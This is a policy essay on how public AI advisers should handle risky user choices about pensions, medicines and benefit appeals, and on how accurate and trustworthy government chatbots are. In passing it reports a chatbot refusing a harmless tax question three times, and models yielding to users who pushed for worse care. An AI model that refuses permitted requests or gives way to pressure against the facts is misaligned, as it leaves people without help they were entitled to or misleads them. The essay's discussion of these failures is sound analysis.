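If a possible loss is large or hard to reverse, the adviser should give a clear warning and sometimes suggest waiting. Emptying a pension is hard to undo because savers who have drawn taxable cash flexibly can normally pay only £10,000 a year into this kind of pension with tax relief. The adviser should judge the size of a loss against what the user would have left, since losing £500 can be worse for someone with £600 than losing £5,000 is for someone with a paid-off house. But people who understand a large, permanent loss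 may still accept it, so size and irreversibility alone do not justify refusing a request.

Pressure, fraud and doubtful capacity are different because they call into question whether the decision is the user's own. They justify questions, a delay or a conversation with a person even on Feinberg's soft paternalist view, which respects every voluntary choice. The signs are often easy to describe. The Money Advice Liaison Group is a membership body for the debt sector. Its *FCA urges people seeking debt advice to watch out for 'red flags'* (2026) reports the FCA's concern that some firms use high-pressure sales tactics or misleading information to steer people towards debt solutions that charge fees, and includes feeling hassled among the red flags.

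Harm to others can justify refusing outright. If a son asks how to empty his mother's pension using her login, the adviser should refuse in order to protect her, not for the son's own good.

The break-even rule for steering, *c*/(*b* + *c*), shows how much these features matter. Suppose a fraudster is after the saver's £60,000, and a week's delay would expose a quarter of such frauds. The delay would save each victim £15,000 on average. If it costs an honest saver £100, it is worthwhile when more than one saver in 151 is a victim (£100 / £15,100). If it costs £2,000 because the saver is behind on the rent, more than about 12% of savers must be victims. A question is much less of a burden than either delay, so the adviser should ask first and suggest waiting only if the answer is worrying. Fraudsters coach people to deny that anyone has contacted them, so "How did you first hear about this?"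 is a better question than "Did someone call you?"

### Unwise choices in health care

Doctors faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and in a vaginal birth there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention this risk. She thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if told of the risk, which she did not consider to be in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

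The court ruled for Montgomery. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but they may not use this exception to prevent a choice they think unwise. The judges added that bombarding a patient with technical details does not meet this duty.

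This is a good standard for an adviser of any design. A reasonable saver would want to know about £13,946 of tax, so the adviser should always mention it. A saver who has mentioned help with the rent also needs to hear about the universal credit limit, though not everyone does. An adviser would make the same mistake as the obstetrician if it hid the option of full withdrawal because too many savers would take it.

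The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions. Others must give a person all practicable help to decide before concluding that they lack capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that they do. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice.

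Someone can therefore be seriously ill and still have the right to decide. In a 1993 case, before the Act, a patient with schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, refused to have a gangrenous foot amputated. A surgeon thought he would probably die without the operation. The High Court found that he had understood, believed and weighed the information. It upheld his refusal, and he survived.

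The Act's code of practice suggests looking further if someone repeatedly makes unwise decisions that put them at significant risk, or makes one that is obviously irrational or out of character. A chatbot that has exchanged only four messages with a saver cannot tell what is out of character, but it can check understanding, for example by asking "How much do you expect to reach your bank account?" A saver who still answers £60,000 after two explanations may need to talk to a person. A saver who answers £46,054 has shown that they understand, even if they want to spend the money on a motorbike.

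An adviser can respect a decision without helping to carry it out. Patients with capacity can refuse any treatment, but they cannot require a doctor to provide one that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate. A public adviser could similarly accept that a saver is entitled to make a risky investment but decline to fill in the application.

### Insistent clients and compulsory guidance

Financial advisers have a similar choice. The FCA calls someone an insistent client if they receive a personal recommendation, decide to do something else and ask the firm to arrange it anyway. The firm can decline, but if it goes ahead, the FCA expects it to explain that it does not recommend the transaction, why it does not, and what the risks are. The client should then acknowledge this, in their own words where possible. Copying out a standard declaration does not show that the client understands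 it. Before drafting a withdrawal request, an AI adviser could similarly ask the saver to type what they will receive and what they will give up.

Parliament went further for defined benefit pensions, which promise an income for life. Since April 2015, anyone who wants to exchange one worth more than £30,000 for a pot of money must first take regulated advice. The pension scheme must check that the person took the advice, but the person is not legally required to follow it. Someone advised against a transfer may still be unable to make one, because many pension companies refuse transfers that go against advice.

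The rule adds a cost, often thousands of pounds, and many firms have stopped offering this kind of advice. How well a compulsory step like this protects people also depends on who provides it. After thousands of members left the British Steel Pension Scheme in 2017 and 2018, the FCA reviewed a sample of the advice to transfer and found nearly half of it unsuitable.

Until 2021, pension schemes often had to make transfers they found suspicious. In 2016, the High Court ruled that a Royal London customer had a legal right to a transfer the company had blocked because it suspected a scam. Regulations that took effect in November 2021 changed this by introducing two kinds of warning sign for transfers between schemes.

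If a pension transfer raises an amber flag, such as high-risk investments, unclear fees or a sudden rise in transfers to the same scheme, the member must attend a MoneyHelper appointment about scams before the transfer can go ahead. The member can still transfer afterwards. A red flag removes the legal right to transfer, so the scheme can refuse. Red flags include an unsolicited approach, pressure to act quickly, an incentive to transfer, and skipping a compulsory appointment.

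The flags can catch harmless transfers too. The rules as drafted made overseas investments an amber flag, although almost any diversified fund holds foreign shares. The rules also leave a large gap because they cover only transfers to another pension scheme. A saver who withdraws £46,054 to a bank account and then sends it to a fraudster never triggers a flag. An AI adviser that asks how the saver heard about an investment could help most with these withdrawals.

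Neither set of pension rules lets anyone block a choice just because its purpose seems foolish. The £30,000 rule depends on the type and value of the pension, and the 2021 rules depend mainly on signs of fraud or pressure.

### Three cases under three designs

The table shows how each design might reply after the user has heard the main facts and asked again.

| Request | Neutral | Paternalistic | User-directed |
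|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pension to a cold caller's scheme | Repeats the signs of fraud and explains that the transfer may be blocked | Refuses to help | Declines to fill in the form, and offers to look for a safer way to get growth |
| Stop an antidepressant tonight | Compares stopping suddenly with reducing the dose gradually | Urges the patient to keep taking it until they see a GP | Helps the patient speak to a pharmacist today and ask the GP for a plan |
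| Withdraw a benefit appeal | Explains the consequences and the steps | Arranges a call with a representative before giving the steps | Checks whether a different kind of hearing would help, then drafts the notice |

A company rings the saver and guarantees 12% a year from holiday apartments abroad. The saver asks the adviser to help transfer the £60,000. Cold calls about pensions have been illegal since January 2019, with narrow exceptions, and a guaranteed return that high is a classic sign of fraud.

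The three designs nearly agree in this case. A neutral adviser should not give the scheme's advantages and disadvantages equal space, because a balanced account of a probable fraud misleads the reader. A user-directed adviser has no reason to fill in the form, since the saver wants a larger pension and would probably lose the one they have. All three should explain the warning signs, show the saver how to check the company on the FCA's register, and offer a call with MoneyHelper. None of them should help if the saver asks what to say to stop the pension company from blocking the transfer.

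The three advisers respond differently if the saver found an authorised provider without any prompting and wants to put the whole pot into shares in small, unlisted companies. The saver could still lose most of the money, but there is no sign of fraud. The neutral adviser explains the risk, the paternalistic one argues for investing a smaller share, and the user-directed one gives a clear warning and then helps.

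Suppose a patient who has taken an antidepressant for two years feels well and wants to stop tonight. Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and sensations like electric shocks, and the National Health Service (NHS) advises reducing the dose gradually, often over weeks or months. Whether the adviser is neutral, paternalistic or user-directed, it should explain this risk and suggest speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. It should not invent a schedule for reducing the dose, because it cannot see the patient's records. If the patient mentions thoughts of suicide, it should direct them to urgent human help straight away.

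A paternalistic adviser has little power over a patient who wants to stop a medicine and won't wait three weeks for the next GP appointment, because the patient can stop without anyone's help. Refusing to discuss it would not prevent this, and might leave the patient unaware of which symptoms should make them seek help. A refusal protects people only when they need the adviser's cooperation to go ahead. A user-directed adviser is better here because it can suggest a pharmacist, who may be able to talk to the patient the same day.

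The adviser also has to keep its facts accurate when the patient argues. Models in the caregiver study often gave in when users kept pressing for worse care. If a patient's daughter asks because she wants her father to stop taking the tablets, the adviser should ask what he wants, because relatives cannot make this decision for an adult who has capacity.

A claimant has appealed after the Department for Work and Pensions refused them personal independence payment, a benefit for the extra costs of disability or long-term illness. They write to an AI adviser, "I can't face a hearing. How do I withdraw?" The standard daily living rate is about £77 a week, or £4,000 a year. Tribunals have decided well over half of these appeals in the claimant's favour in recent years. At a 60% chance of success, the appeal would be worth about £2,400 for the first year alone. At 30%, which may be closer for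 a weak case, it would be worth about £1,200. Some people would reasonably give up either amount to avoid months of worry.

Whichever design is used, the adviser should tell the claimant the success rate, because a claimant who assumes that appeals are hopeless is deciding on a false belief. It should also explain that a tribunal can reduce an existing award, and that someone who withdraws normally has a month to ask for the case to be reinstated. The claimant risks little by delaying the decision, because the appeal continues if they do nothing.

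The designs differ in how hard they look for an alternative. A user-directed adviser would ask which part of the process the claimant can't face. If it is the journey or sitting in a room with strangers, the claimant may be able to ask for a telephone hearing or a decision on the papers. If it is the whole process, the adviser would draft the notice. A neutral adviser might list those alternatives without asking, and a paternalistic one would press the claimant to keep going.

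Impartiality is weaker in this case than in the pension cases. The government saves about £4,000 a year if a claimant with a good case gives up, so a government-run adviser has a conflict of interest even when it only explains how to withdraw. This is a good reason to offer to transfer the claimant to an independent charity.

### Handing over to a person

Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales, has tried having human advisers deal with clients while AI supports the advisers. Its branches in Greater Manchester developed the tool, Caddy, with the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations' *Building Caddy* (2025), the tool aims to help advisers answer clients faster and more confidently, and to reduce the demands on their supervisors.

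Citizens Advice piloted Caddy, an AI tool for its advisers, in six local offices for four to six weeks. An adviser types a question into the office's usual chat software. Caddy identifies the topic, searches public guidance and internal training material, and drafts an answer, which a supervisor checks before the adviser uses it. Stanford Law School lists four principles behind this design: clients always speak to a human, a supervisor reviews every AI-generated response, Caddy uses only pre-approved sources, and advisers know when they are using AI-generated information.

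DSIT's *Caddy* reports early results from a randomised trial in which supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without changes. An answer took about four minutes to write, check and return. Advisers with the tool were 1.5 times as likely as those without it to resolve a client's issue, and twice as likely to say they felt confident. These results are promising, but the ratios alone don't show how large the gains were. A rise from 20% to 30% of issues resolved and one from 60% to 90% would both count as 1.5 times. The trial also measured advisers' work rather than what later happened to clients.

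One draft in five still needed changes, which matters a great deal if someone is about to withdraw an appeal. Supervisors are supposed to catch these drafts, but they may read less carefully after approving several good ones. Citizens Advice could test this by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and counting how many supervisors notice.

Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a tool that drafts letters after a client's conversation with an adviser, summarising the advice given. Of the more than 500 letters produced in two pilots, over 45% were ready to send and a further 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. The adviser took part in the conversation, so they are well placed to spot a mistake. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) similarly requires a member of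 staff to review each AI-written care plan for accuracy, and notes that there is little evidence so far that AI can make such plans truly personal.

Debt charities have also considered letting clients use AI directly. The Money and Pensions Service funded MALG and an AI company, Wyser, to find out what safeguards this would need. According to Credit Connect's *MALG secures funding for debt advice research* (2026), the research used one-to-one interviews with people across the debt advice sector in January and February 2026. The interviews covered the risks of self-service tools, how clients behave with them and when they could be safe. Wyser's founder, Mark Pearce, called the work exploratory and said it would not evaluate any product.

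The results came out in April as an evidence report, a safe-use framework and a three-level "Debt Advice AI Roadmap". The roadmap gives charities and regulators a common vocabulary for the tools they use now or may use later, so regulators could match their guidance to each kind of tool. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports the main conclusion that organisations cannot introduce self-service AI without robust safeguards, because debt cases are complex, many clients are vulnerable and the public does not yet trust the technology. Pearce saw the most value in cutting advisers' paperwork and in carefully designed self-service tools "for the right clients at the right moments".

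That is sensible, but interviews cannot show which clients and moments are the right ones. Debt professionals have an interest in keeping people in the process, and Wyser has an interest in selling AI. The study is better evidence of whether the sector is ready. MALG says the study found that advisers need the confidence to judge AI, not just use it, and that organisations are lagging behind. The two partners have since won funding for a follow-up project to train advisers and help clients.

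These designs all depend on having enough staff. An adviser that refers a worried saver at 11 p.m. to a phone line that opens at 9 a.m. has in effect suggested a delay, and if the next appointment is five weeks away, it has come close to refusing. In a good handover, the adviser books the appointment and, with the saver's permission, passes on a short summary. It should also deal with anything urgent, for example by telling the saver not to sign anything before the call.

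### The cost of too much caution

Turning away a risky request looks safe to a service's staff because they don't see what the user does next. Some users will ask a commercial chatbot instead. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports an FCA finding that more than a quarter of British consumers trust AI for financial advice, although AI advice lacks the protections of regulated advice.

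Others will not use a chatbot. McRae (2026), in *Gen Z still wants a human to help with debt advice*, reports that almost half of people aged 18 to 34 would not use AI for any financial task. DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024) studied 45 people for the FCA and the competition regulator. Participants were open to AI help with money but thought debt advice required speaking to a human. The sample was small and AI has changed a great deal since, but a handover to a human would suit people like these much better than a refusal.

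Commercial chatbots can give helpful financial advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, which found that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. But the AI adjusted spending poorly after a loss of income and recommended too little gradual drawdown in retirement. Both weaknesses matter for someone thinking of emptying a pension. Blumberg (2026), who interviewed Choukhmane's co-author Tim de Silva, reports that prompts written by women or by people with less financial knowledge received recommendations that led to less wealth. The people a public service is most meant to protect may therefore lose the most if it turns them away and they use a commercial chatbot instead.

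Bad advice can also make later help less effective. In *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, its response to the Mills Review, Citizens Advice told the FCA that some clients refuse to believe its advisers when a chatbot has told them something different. Others had already acted on bad advice from chatbots and suffered for it.

Refusing a risky request can prevent fewer mistakes than giving a warning and then helping. Suppose 1,000 savers are about to make a costly mistake. If the adviser warns them clearly and then helps, 30% change their minds, so 300 avoid the mistake. If it refuses, half of them leave for a chatbot that dissuades only 10% of its users, while 40% of those who stay change their minds. Then 200 of the savers who stay and 50 of those who leave avoid the mistake, 250 in all. At these rates, refusing prevents more mistakes only if more than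 two-thirds of the savers stay.

The real rates are uncertain, but a public service could estimate them. With their consent, it could ask a sample of the people it refused what they did over the following month. It could then compare their answers with those of people who received a warning and help. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, such as the inheritance tax question that GOV.UK Chat refused to answer three times.

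Warnings can also be excessive. In the 2024 study, warnings made participants feel more personally responsible for bad outcomes and expect less of the organisation providing the tool. A general notice that AI can make mistakes may therefore shift blame to users without giving them anything they can act on. A specific warning, such as "You would receive £46,054, not £60,000", is shorter and gives the saver a reason to reconsider.

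## How accurate public chatbots are and when trust is warranted

A warning such as "You would receive £46,054, not £60,000" helps only if the figure is right, and savers who need to ask cannot easily check it. Several organisations have tested how often chatbots give correct facts about government and money. Fewer have tested whether using chatbots leads people to make better decisions, and those results are much less encouraging.

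### GOV.UK Chat's two pilots

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat over 18 months before opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used it inside the app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. Answer accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits the rise to its data scientists and better underlying models.

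Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so one that explains only three of four conditions fails. The team says inaccurate answers often dealt with some aspects of a question but not others. The test is strict, but because it uses GOV.UK as the standard, an answer that repeats an unclear or outdated page could still pass.

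Now that it can ask clarifying questions, the tool answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get a fully accurate answer, 9 get an answer with errors or omissions, and 12 get no answer. Flawed answers are more dangerous than no answer, because people who get no answer know they have to look elsewhere.

The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people responded. Even if they were a random sample of users, the true share who found it useful could be from about 60% to 86%. People who volunteer to test a government app are also probably keener on it than most people.

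GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. Some users said the tool had saved them a phone call, and for them the most useful comparison would be with call-centre staff. The team's list of research methods does not include that comparison.

### What outside testers found

LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions in May 2026. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other circumstances could still require a return.

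When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot wrongly answered that no tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value. Suppose the owner bought a flat to let for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000. After the £3,000 annual allowance, a higher-rate taxpayer would owe 24% of £97,000, or £23,280, despite receiving nothing from the sister. The answer could have been right for someone giving away the only home they had ever owned, but the chatbot left out that condition, which was what the user most needed to know.

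The winter fuel answer failed for a different reason. The chatbot applied the right rule without information about the person's total income.

LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, although it cautioned that its samples were much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings could be right. If four-fifths of questions are easy, a tool that answers 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones correctly will average 90%. Someone with a complicated tax question would then face a 30% error rate, compared with 10% overall.

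The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested general-purpose models on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, contains more than 22,000 synthetic questions, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?", matched to answers from GOV.UK. The researchers compared these answers with responses from models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o. The models were generally accurate, but the quality of their responses varied widely, and every model gave some badly wrong answers.

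Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Following that answer could cost a parent money and cause months of worry. Another model, Qwen3-32B, told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

Some models also gave such long answers that users might miss the part they needed. When the researchers made models answer more briefly, accuracy fell. A public service therefore can't rely on tests of long answers if it shortens them for release, because the shorter versions may contain new mistakes. The use of synthetic questions is another limitation, because real users write things like "do I need to give you back my heating payment?", and a model has to work out which benefit they mean. The results are a better guide to what a saver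 might get from a commercial chatbot than from GOV.UK Chat, which may use only GOV.UK content.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, run by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, because asking each question once cannot show whether the answer will change from day to day. Staff marked the responses on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested subjects.

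Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which was also the mistake in the maternity grant answer. Answers to pension questions are prone to both errors because tax rules can change each April and Scotland sets its own income tax bands. The correct figure of £13,946 for a saver in England, for example, does not apply to one in Glasgow.

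### New York's MyCity and the American tax service

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help people run businesses. Colin Lecher (2024), in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, reported for The Markup that it gave advice contrary to the city's own rules. It told users that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

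The city kept the chatbot online and added stronger disclaimers. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut it down, calling it "functionally unusable" and citing its cost. Reporters had found the errors by asking ordinary questions, which suggests that the city could have found them before launch. The errors were most likely to harm tenants and workers who had never used the chatbot, and who would not have been protected by users' care in accepting risks for themselves.

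The US Treasury's inspector for tax administration examined the chat services of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2026. According to *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026), incorrect answers could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Such errors are hard for a service to notice because a taxpayer may leave the chat satisfied and learn of the mistake a year later, when nobody connects it with the chatbot.

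### Accurate answers and poor decisions

Two pilots by FCA staff show how accurate content can fail to help. The first, *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain financial terms such as "annuity" in simple language. FCA staff rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, misinformation, jargon and the example it gave. More than 90% of the responses from each model scored 4 or 5. The reading age fell from 14–16 to about 9 or 10, although some examples were too childish for adults.

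The second pilot tested such material on consumers who had to choose a savings account. One group had a page of questions and answers, another had the page and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. Adding the chatbot to the page did not help people choose the right account, and those with only the chatbot chose worse than both other groups. Low use explains part of this, but even people who used the chatbot a lot did worse than those with the page.

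Participants could ask this chatbot only questions from a set list, so a modern assistant that answers freely might do much better. As in the insurers' trial, people's opinions were a poor guide to how well they had done. Those in the chatbot groups chose worse on average, but were more likely to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions in future.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a larger gap in health. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. They asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, often a search engine.

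When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Information was lost in the conversations between users and models. Some users left out important symptoms. Models often mentioned the right condition among several others, and users did not know which to take seriously. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, models advised one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers also had AI models play the patients, but results from these simulated users did not reliably predict how real people would fare.

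The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current ones know more and often ask better questions. These improvements should help, but the 2024 models already named the conditions almost perfectly when they had the full description. Only a new trial with real users could show how much of the gap between the models' accuracy alone and with users has closed.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways, and collected 960 responses. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. In borderline cases, its recommendations also shifted when a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. The researchers used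 written cases rather than real patients and made many of them deliberately difficult.

Results are better where the user is a professional. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI system that checked clinicians' notes and alerted them to possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study and supplied the model, so it had an interest in the result. Still, clinicians know which symptoms to record and can recognise a poor suggestion, both of which Oxford's participants found hard. This is also a reason to favour tools such as Caddy, in which a trained adviser stands between the model and the client.

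### Accuracy about facts and about what is best

An evaluator can check £13,946 against the tax rules on GOV.UK, but can't check "you should wait until April" in the same way, because whether it is right depends on what the saver needs the money for. GOV.UK has no page on whether this saver should pay off a card, repair a roof or leave the money alone. A chatbot could therefore score 100% on the pilots' measure and still give users poor advice about what to do.

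To make a recommendation, a chatbot must apply a general rule to a particular person. Evaluators can test this step but often neglect it. The winter fuel answer went wrong at this step. Evaluators can find such mistakes by writing questions that leave out an important fact and checking whether the chatbot asks for it.

Recommendations are easier to evaluate when people share a clear goal. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier FCA trial in which a simple automated tool significantly improved how borrowers repaid their debts. Most people who owe money on several cards want to pay as little interest as possible, so researchers can work out the best repayments and compare people's choices with them. They can't do that for a saver choosing between a bigger pension and a year of travel.

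Accuracy rates also count all errors equally. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain a mistake. Nine cost the user £20 each, and the tenth persuades a saver to withdraw everything in March, which costs them £4,054. The average loss is about £42 per answer, and the one serious mistake accounts for 96% of it. A service that halved its small errors would raise its accuracy to about 94% but hardly help its users. Services should therefore publish the rate of serious errors separately.

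A neutral adviser's mistakes distort the comparison between options, but users still see the alternatives and can follow the links. The risk of at least one mistake grows in long conversations. If each of five factual answers has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

An error does more damage when a user-directed adviser also carries out the task. A saver who reads a wrong figure may notice it before ringing the pension company, but if the adviser fills in and sends the form, the withdrawal goes through with the mistake in it. The adviser should therefore show the saver the amount, the tax and its assumptions before sending anything. It does not, however, need to work out what the saver ought to want, because the saver has already told it what to do.

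A paternalistic adviser has to be right about both the facts and the person's circumstances. In the earlier break-even example, steering was worthwhile only if the adviser's judgement was right more than 80% of the time. Suppose its facts are right 90% of the time and, when they are, it judges the saver's circumstances correctly 85% of the time. If a factual error always leads it to steer people wrongly, it is right in 76.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.85), below the threshold. To break even, it would have to judge circumstances correctly about 89% of the time. No published test of a public chatbot has measured how often it judges users' circumstances correctly, so nobody running one can yet claim that it meets the threshold.

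### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that building public trust, which governments often speak of doing for AI, is the wrong goal. In *A Question of Trust* (2002) and *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which an adviser has or lacks. A fraudster can win plenty of trust without being trustworthy. People do well when they trust trustworthy advisers and not others, so raising trust in an unreliable service makes them worse off.

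O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability, always in relation to a particular task. Someone may sensibly trust a schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus. Similarly, a saver could trust GOV.UK Chat to explain the tax-free quarter but still check anything it says about giving away a house.

To place trust well, people need evidence they can use. The saver can't judge from a score of 90% across all topics whether to believe this answer about this pension. Scores for each topic would help more, as would a link to the exact paragraph an answer relies on. O'Neill is also sceptical of transparency that consists only of publishing material, because most people cannot assess it. A technical record of the chatbot's software might help a journalist or an auditor, but few savers would know how to use it.

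*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of the consumers surveyed already trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that one in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest where choices felt complex or important, particularly debt advice, pensions and investments. Few people realised that they would have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose tool misled them.

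By O'Neill's standard, whether 26% is too high or too low depends on which questions people trust a chatbot to answer. It would be too high if those people trusted a chatbot with every financial question, and too low if the others ignored it even for simple definitions. More worryingly, people who trust these tools often don't know what protection they lack, so their trust is partly mistaken. Demand is also strongest for decisions where errors are expensive and hard to undo. The survey measured what people said about commercial tools, and they might behave differently with a free service that carries a government logo.

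Experiments on government chatbots suggest that trust depends on the subject. In *An experimental study of public trust in AI chatbots in the public sector*, Naomi Aoki (2020) asked people in Japan how far they would trust answers from a chatbot or a human official. They trusted the chatbot more on sorting household rubbish than on support for parents, which is reasonable because rubbish rules are simpler than family problems. Telling them that the chatbot would serve citizens better, for instance by giving prompt and consistent answers, raised trust slightly. But participants had no evidence about how accurate the chatbot was on either subject.

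In a second experiment, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" for public trust in AI* (2021), Aoki found that people trusted AI more to plan nursing care when told that humans would still be involved in the decision. A public body could exploit this by promising human oversight and then employing supervisors who approve everything, because the promise would raise trust whether or not they caught any mistakes. Publishing how often supervisors change the AI's drafts would give people a better reason to believe the promise.

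Trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, although those answers were no more accurate. Some GOV.UK Chat users made a similar mistake by taking the crown logo as a guarantee. Ahmed and colleagues mention another FCA study in which more complex explanations made consumers more confident that they could challenge a wrong AI credit decision, but sometimes made them worse at doing so.

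Chatbots can help users by admitting doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Vaguer wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. A public adviser could express doubt selectively, for example by saying "I'm not sure this applies to you, because I don't know whether you have other income." If it expressed the same doubt about every answer, users couldn't tell which answers were less reliable.

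### Speaking freely to the body that pays or taxes you

People can trust an adviser's facts and still not want to tell it anything. The Money and Pensions Service is sponsored by the Department for Work and Pensions, which also pays universal credit. Suppose a claimant wants to know whether lending £5,000 to a brother would count as giving away savings. A free adviser should answer questions like this, but the claimant may worry that asking will start an investigation.

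People may find it easier to tell a chatbot about a gambling debt than to tell a specialist on the phone. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to an on-screen interviewer about their health and feelings. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. But the experiment concerned embarrassment. A claimant who fears losing money cares about who can read the conversation afterwards, and a chatbot usually leaves a fuller record than a phone call.

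Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz (1992) found in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* that elaborate promises of confidentiality made people less willing to take part in a survey, apparently because the promises led them to expect more sensitive questions. For chatbots, a short, exact statement of who can see a conversation, and for how long, is likely to work better than a page of promises.

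Such a statement became harder to write in November 2026, when newspapers reported that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) might gain access to people's conversations with AI. IBTimes UK's *HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat Records* (2026) had the more alarming headline, but it explained that the proposals neither mentioned AI nor gave HMRC unrestricted access to chats.

HMRC can already demand information and documents that it reasonably requires to check someone's tax, under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008. Section 114 of the same Act lets officers inspect the computers involved. The draft clause, *s114 and Sch 36 FA 2008 information powers Draft Legislation*, would change section 114 as follows.

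| Part of section 114 | Present law | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Computer records" | "Digital information" |
| What officers may inspect | "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" | "anything" |
| What it must have a connection with | A relevant document | A relevant document, "relevant information, or a relevant thing" |
| Who must give reasonable help | People who use the computer or are in charge of it | The same people, and whoever "created, developed or produced that thing" |

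A "relevant thing" is anything that holds information HMRC can legally require from someone or inspect. The clause contains no reference to AI, chatbots or conversations. In its explanatory note, *L Day 2026 EN Civil Tax Reforms* (2026), HMRC lists what "anything" should cover, including web-based systems, software logic, metadata, transaction logs and cloud servers. HMRC explains that tax information may no longer be stored on one identifiable computer, and that the information officers need to understand a figure may not exist as a separate document.

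The note also says that the clause creates no "free-standing" power to obtain information, so HMRC would still need to use an existing power. Requests would still have to be reasonable, some notices would still need a tribunal's approval, and people would keep any rights of appeal.

On this wording, a landlord's chat working out expenses for a tax return could fall within section 114, because it may show how the landlord reached the figure. Even under the present law, HMRC might be able to demand a saved copy. HMRC would find it much harder to obtain a conversation about whether to retire early, unless it contained something needed to check the person's tax. The change may matter more for developers, because an AI company or public body that built an adviser could have to help officers inspect it.

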